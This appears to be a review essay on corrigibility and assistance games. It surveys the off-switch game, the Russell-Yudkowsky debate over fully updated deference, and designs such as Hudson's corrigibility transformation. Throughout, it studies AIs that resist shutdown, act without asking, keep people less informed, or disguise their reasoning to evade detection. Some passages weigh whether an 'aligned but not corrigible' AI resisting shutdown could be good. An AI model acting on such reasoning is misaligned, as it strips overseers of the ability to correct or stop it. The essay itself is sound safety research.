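People may also have no settled preference between two options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the usual way of training language models on human feedback forces people to pick one of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick differently on different days. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the AI. The AI would then have less reason to defer, because it would mistake the person's inability to compare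 the answers for an error.

### More rounds, and questions that cost something

Freedman and Gleave leave the AI's model intact and change the rules of the off-switch game. In their example, the AI has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. If this were the only round, the AI would obey. But with 99 rounds left, it may earn up to 99 points by finding a better action. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next round.

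They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects a proposal without ordering a shutdown. A rational human will say "wait" if the AI has something better to offer and will order a shutdown only if it doesn't, so the AI gains nothing by staying on after a shutdown order.

As in the one-round game, human mistakes can undo this, and Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more of them as plans get longer and harder to judge. They suggest having the AI ask only about small, simple steps, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the task. A household robot that asked whether to shut down before picking up each mug would be useless. If asking has any downside, the AI's best policy is probably to act without asking when it is fairly sure.

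The disobedience in these examples is mild, because the AI usually pauses or waits for more information and is unlikely to take the action that prompted the shutdown order. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. Carey's faulty AI is much more dangerous, because it takes the action the human is trying to stop.

A commenter on the post argues that misspecification matters more than human error, because an AI can allow for people's mistakes if it knows exactly how they make them and its prior covers their real values. The commenter also doubts that small steps are safe to approve, because a person asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what they were for.

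### Agents that avoid learning

The case for deference also assumes that the AI wants to learn. Neth gives several reasons why it might not. Some decision theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such agents may turn down free information because it could mislead them. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may do the same. Designers might have good reasons to build either kind, such as wanting an AI to share their caution.

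Even an agent that maximises expected utility may refuse to learn if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will have to approximate it. A sufficiently advanced AI would also realise that it is a physical system whose updating could malfunction. If there is any chance that it will update incorrectly, there are some decisions in which it would do better to reject the evidence.

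An AI that does value learning may still act without asking, as in Neth's hotel example. If its confidence in the action is reasonable, this may be the right decision. But an AI with a strange prior could use the same reasoning to dismiss a good objection. In another of Neth's examples, an AI is so confident in its plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange.

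The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but Neth argues that they must still specify a prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. He adds that even if an AI defers almost every time, a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume failures will be rare.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

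Garber and colleagues remove both human error and mistakes in the AI's model, but let the human and the AI each see something the other can't. In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

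| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. The AI can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the AI asks, and again allows it only on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4.

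If the person knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without loss. Short of that, Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can defer less when the person learns more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the AI's best policy is to run one kind of code without asking.

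Better communication can also make the AI defer less. An AI that can tell the person everything it sees can always defer without lowering the payoff. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, adding one more can change it from always asking to almost never asking. And if the person doesn't consider what the AI's question implies, giving them more information can lower the payoff, so the AI might prefer to keep them less informed.

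Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. In their model, the AI bypasses the person only when doing so gives that person a higher expected payoff, but they note that a payoff function may not capture everything the person wants. It could also contain an error like the one Carey describes. An AI that wrongly valued legacy code on version 2.0 at +1 instead of −1 would also run it without asking, so the person could not tell from the AI's silence that anything was wrong.

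## Does the argument defeat the assistance-game approach?

Russell rejects the argument. In October 2022, Scott Alexander explained it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and published Russell's objections with Yudkowsky's replies. Russell and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other. They disagree about how easily an AI could end up with a badly wrong goal, and about how much it matters that an AI with a good goal would also refuse to shut down.

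### Could the AI become certain of a bad goal?

Russell thinks the argument misunderstands his proposal. He argues that an AI that wants only paperclips, in whatever colour, must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to everything else people might want. In his view, the example shows only the familiar point that an AI with a fixed goal won't want people to switch it off. His AI would start with a prior that rules out very little and narrow it gradually. As long as it might still learn something, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

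Yudkowsky's objection doesn't require certainty, since a fully updated AI may still be unsure what people want. But an AI can also become almost certain of something false, even if its prior included the truth. Suppose it thinks a smoker is equally likely to want to smoke and to want to quit, and assumes that on any given day people do what they want 90 percent of the time. Each day the person smokes multiplies the odds that they want to smoke by nine. After ten days, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one, yet plenty of people who smoke every day want to quit. The AI went wrong because it used a bad rule for turning behaviour into evidence. It would do better if it also listened to what the smoker said, but then it would need a rule for how much to believe them.

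Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. In a comment on a post by michaelcohen (2023), *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, he says his two main objections to value uncertainty as a safeguard for superintelligent AI are instead that designers can't guarantee that the prior includes the truth, which he takes to be Carey's point, and that they can't ensure the AI interprets its observations correctly. Designers choose what probability to assume for a behaviour under a given utility function, so the AI can't simply check that assumption against the world.

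Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, found that the natural assumption that people choose nearly optimal moves can be far off. They were building an AI assistant to help people construct houses in the video game Minecraft, and needed a model of how people build. Two of their models made this assumption. Both predicted real players badly, and finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25 percent. Models trained to imitate recordings of players predicted their moves much better.

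### Would a small error matter?

Russell also considers a prior that excludes the true human utility function but includes one that is 0.1 percent different. He takes this to mean that people would get at least 99.9 percent of what an AI with the true function would have given them. That is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. In the earlier example, where resisting shutdown is worth 95 and shutting down is worth 60, such an error would reduce the 95 to about 94.9.

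This measures the error by how much people lose when the AI acts on it. Two functions can be similar in other ways and still lead to very different outcomes. Suppose an AI's function matches human values on 999 of 1,000 possible outcomes, none of which scores above 100. It gives the last outcome 200 points, but people would give it zero. The functions disagree on only 0.1 percent of the outcomes, yet the AI will choose an outcome worth nothing to people.

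Yudkowsky expects every rule anyone can currently state to produce errors with this sort of result. But people leave an enormous amount of evidence that they don't want to die, so a rule would have to be badly wrong to miss it. A rule would more easily be wrong about what people would want from a future unlike anything they have known.

Alexander declined to judge between the two, but thought the main question was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. If it could, he thought Yudkowsky's position made sense, and if not, Russell's did.

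### Would the AI ask before it watched?

Yudkowsky expects the AI to prefer avoiding shutdown until it has learned enough, a policy that begins with observation. Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as an action like any other in the off-switch game. If the AI isn't sure that people will allow it to keep observing, perhaps because doing so would use scarce resources or block a railway line, it will ask first. If observing is certain to be harmless, Russell sees no problem.

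Asking helps only if a refusal can change the AI's decision. In the example, resisting scores higher under both functions the AI considers possible, so a refusal gives it no reason to stop. Suppose it also considers a function under which resisting people's orders loses 500 points and shutting down is still worth 60. It will then obey if the refusal raises the probability of that function above about 6 percent. A weak prior would include many functions of this kind, which supports Russell.

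The AI might learn for certain that people want to remain in charge. Deference would then be part of its ideal target, and it would keep deferring after it was fully updated. But this depends on the AI learning that preference correctly, so it would not protect people if the rule for learning preferences was faulty.

### Progress towards what?

Alexander had complained that the proposal moves the programmers' difficulty from writing down human values to writing down a correct rule for inferring them. He also doubts that people have utility functions at all, and wouldn't want a superintelligence to act on what he has wished for on his worst days.

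Russell replied with an analogy. A programmer asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number might instead write an algorithm for finding square roots and prove it correct. Russell argued that, by Alexander's reasoning, this would only move the problem up a level, and computer science would never have made any progress.

Yudkowsky agrees that looking for a rule that could learn all human preferences is progress towards an aligned sovereign, but denies that it is progress towards an AI that people can shut down. A perfect rule would produce a perfect sovereign, which still wouldn't let anyone switch it off or edit the rule. If the programmers had left out a line of code, the AI wouldn't let them put it back. The analogy to a square-root program fails here, because a faulty square-root program doesn't stop anyone from fixing it.

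### Aligned but not corrigible

If the AI has learned what people want, its refusal to shut down may be good for them. A defender of value uncertainty can therefore accept that the AI will resist, and ask whether it is right to resist. So far, the scores in the example have been the AI's own. The table adds what each choice would be worth by human values, assuming people would achieve 60 by themselves in either case.

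| Are human values among the AI's candidates? | AI's own score for resisting | Worth to people if it resists | Worth to people if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95 | 95 | 60 |
| No, and its target is worthless to them | 95 | 0 | 60 |

In the first case, shutting the AI down would be a mistake that made people 35 points worse off. In the second, misspecification causes them to lose everything they could have achieved. If these were the only two cases, people should want the AI to resist only if they were more than about 63 percent sure that their values were on the list. The AI can't share their doubt, because it assigns the second case zero probability.

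A more capable AI would not necessarily make fewer mistakes about whether to shut down. Greater intelligence should correct its errors of fact, but the meta-utility function partly determines what counts as a mistake. An AI in the second case could therefore be right about every fact and still score resistance at 95.

In principle, designers could include human values in the AI's prior by giving some probability to every utility function a computer program could express. But Carey's objection about computing with such a broad prior applies, and the AI would still need a correct rule for interpreting behaviour.

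Shah thinks that if these difficulties somehow vanished, it would be fine for the AI to maximise expected utility, even though it would prevent us from shutting it down. He calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that, in a version of the off-switch game, an AI can satisfy the requirements for corrigibility and still do more harm than good, or violate them and do more good than harm.

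Many people want corrigibility because they expect value learning to go wrong and want to survive the mistake. Value uncertainty can't protect them in the long run, since the AI stops deferring whether or not it has learned the right values. It might still help for a while. If cognitive science advanced as fast as AI, designers could keep supplying models of human values good enough for the systems of the time. People could use the extra time, and the help of those systems, to look for a more lasting safeguard.

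How long that would last depends on how quickly the AI runs out of things to learn. michaelcohen suggests replacing uncertainty with expected information gain, which measures how badly the AI's present beliefs would approximate those it expects to hold some number of steps later. The post says the gain falls to zero "pretty fast", but Shah pointed out that the theorem it cites covers only the limit, not the speed.

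In the same discussion, michaelcohen adds that the AI would need to understand the true utility function well by the time it had little left to learn. Shah thinks this could be a modest requirement for ordinary tasks, since a household robot doesn't need to find the best cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

### The effect on research

Some alignment researchers reject assistance games, citing Yudkowsky's argument. Others value the games as a precise statement of the problem, but not as a solution. An assistance game describes what a helpful AI should achieve, but designers still have to supply the prior and the rule for interpreting behaviour, which is where most of the difficulty lies. On this reading, the argument doesn't undermine the game as a description of the problem, but anyone who wants an AI that always permits correction must add that as a separate requirement.

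Laidlaw and colleagues give different reasons for the neglect of assistance games. They write that researchers had largely dismissed these games for complex settings because choosing good actions under uncertainty about the reward seemed computationally intractable, and because the AI needs an accurate model of people.

Their Minecraft assistant addresses both problems. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work, and the assistant isn't told which one the person wants. With a simulated builder, it completed 26 percent of the house itself and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper completed only 3 percent. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant also learned from corrections.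 In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the other extra blocks.

In a related part of the 2022 exchange, Russell responded to Alexander's argument that nobody knew how to fit inverse reinforcement learning into the way modern AIs learn. Russell replied that this applied only to deep learning, and that even AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, relied on old-fashioned tree search. Yudkowsky agreed that programmers can train such a system to pursue a simple goal in an artificial world they fully understand, but he doubted that they could direct it at things in the outside world, such as the actual paperclips in front of a webcam.

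The Minecraft assistant extends AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the person's goal and next action. The assistant shows that deep learning can handle a large assistance game, but only in the kind of world Yudkowsky had already conceded. The goal is a grid of blocks, and a program can check each block against it. The game also has no off switch, so we can't tell from it whether the assistant would keep deferring to the person after learning the design.

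Even here, a small change to the reward could create a conflict with the user. During development, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding a different assistant only for its own correct moves, to make learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the user from acting so that it could make those moves itself.

They hope to train language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the moves and a task description hidden from the assistant. Another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This training could encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions, but any flaw in the judge would carry over into the reward. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, still lists the approach as an active programme, with Russell and Anca Dragan among its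 researchers.

### Building deference in separately

Several recent designs don't rely on uncertainty to make an AI defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rewards the AI separately for five things: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task, including the extra 35 points from resisting shutdown in the example, can make up for a failure to wait. So in a single round, the best policy is always to wait, whatever the AI believes about human values.

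The guarantee for many rounds is much narrower. Its conditions can hold only if the AI values a reward one round away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Such an AI would care very little about the long future that gives Yudkowsky's AI its reason to resist. An AI that waits for approval before every action would also be tiresome to use, like the household robot that asks before picking up each mug.

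In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) deliberately makes the AI short-sighted. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for reaching a target, with an even chance that someone orders it to shut down on the way. It can press a button to block such orders, but it loses 1 point for doing so. If it goes straight to the target, it gets 10 points if it refuses orders and 5 on average if it accepts them. If it can't refuse, it will press the button and get 9.

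Hudson first calculates what each route would be worth to the AI if it refused orders without penalty. The AI then receives that amount as a reward as soon as it chooses a route, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting orders. Going straight and accepting orders now earns a reward of 10 plus the bonus, while pressing the button earns at most 9 plus the bonus. Since the AI cares only about this immediate reward, it has no reason to protect its future.

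Under this method, the AI may still block orders if it can do so without giving anything up. The method worked in simple grid worlds. In an experiment with language models, including a version of it in the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

Hudson objects that the original off-switch result assumes an AI already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. The transformation applies to nearly any goal, so designers could presumably use it on an assistance-game agent too.

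Benavoli and colleagues keep the assistance game, including the AI's uncertainty, but make the AI treat an order to shut down as more important than any amount of success at its task. People prefer shutdown when they ask for it, and prefer the AI to keep working when they don't. Benavoli and colleagues note that this simple idea is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

### Is the extra protection worth its cost?

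Thorstad warns that some designs for preventing shutdown resistance sacrifice a lot of performance. One example is an agent trained to be neutral about how long it runs. When collecting coins in a small grid, it chooses at random between a short run and a longer one, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the longer one.

Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown literature has shown such sacrifices to be necessary. Like the Berkeley group, Thorstad treats a request to shut down as evidence that continuing could end in disaster. To expect the AI to cause an existential catastrophe despite an emphatic warning, we have to assume that it badly misunderstands what people want or hardly cares. Thorstad thinks that assumption needs its own defence, since an AI could often disobey people without causing a catastrophe, just as a dog can often disobey its owner without killing them.

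The AI in Yudkowsky's argument learns from the request and resists anyway, so Thorstad's point about evidence doesn't remove the AI's incentive to resist. But resistance would be catastrophic only if the AI's target were very bad.

Thorstad's criticism of a theorem about trained agents provides some evidence against a very bad target. The theorem assumes that we can't predict anything from training about how an AI will behave in new situations. Current systems are more predictable than that. For example, one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. This is a reason to doubt that learned values must be wildly wrong in new situations, although the evidence comes from systems much weaker than the ones Yudkowsky has in mind.
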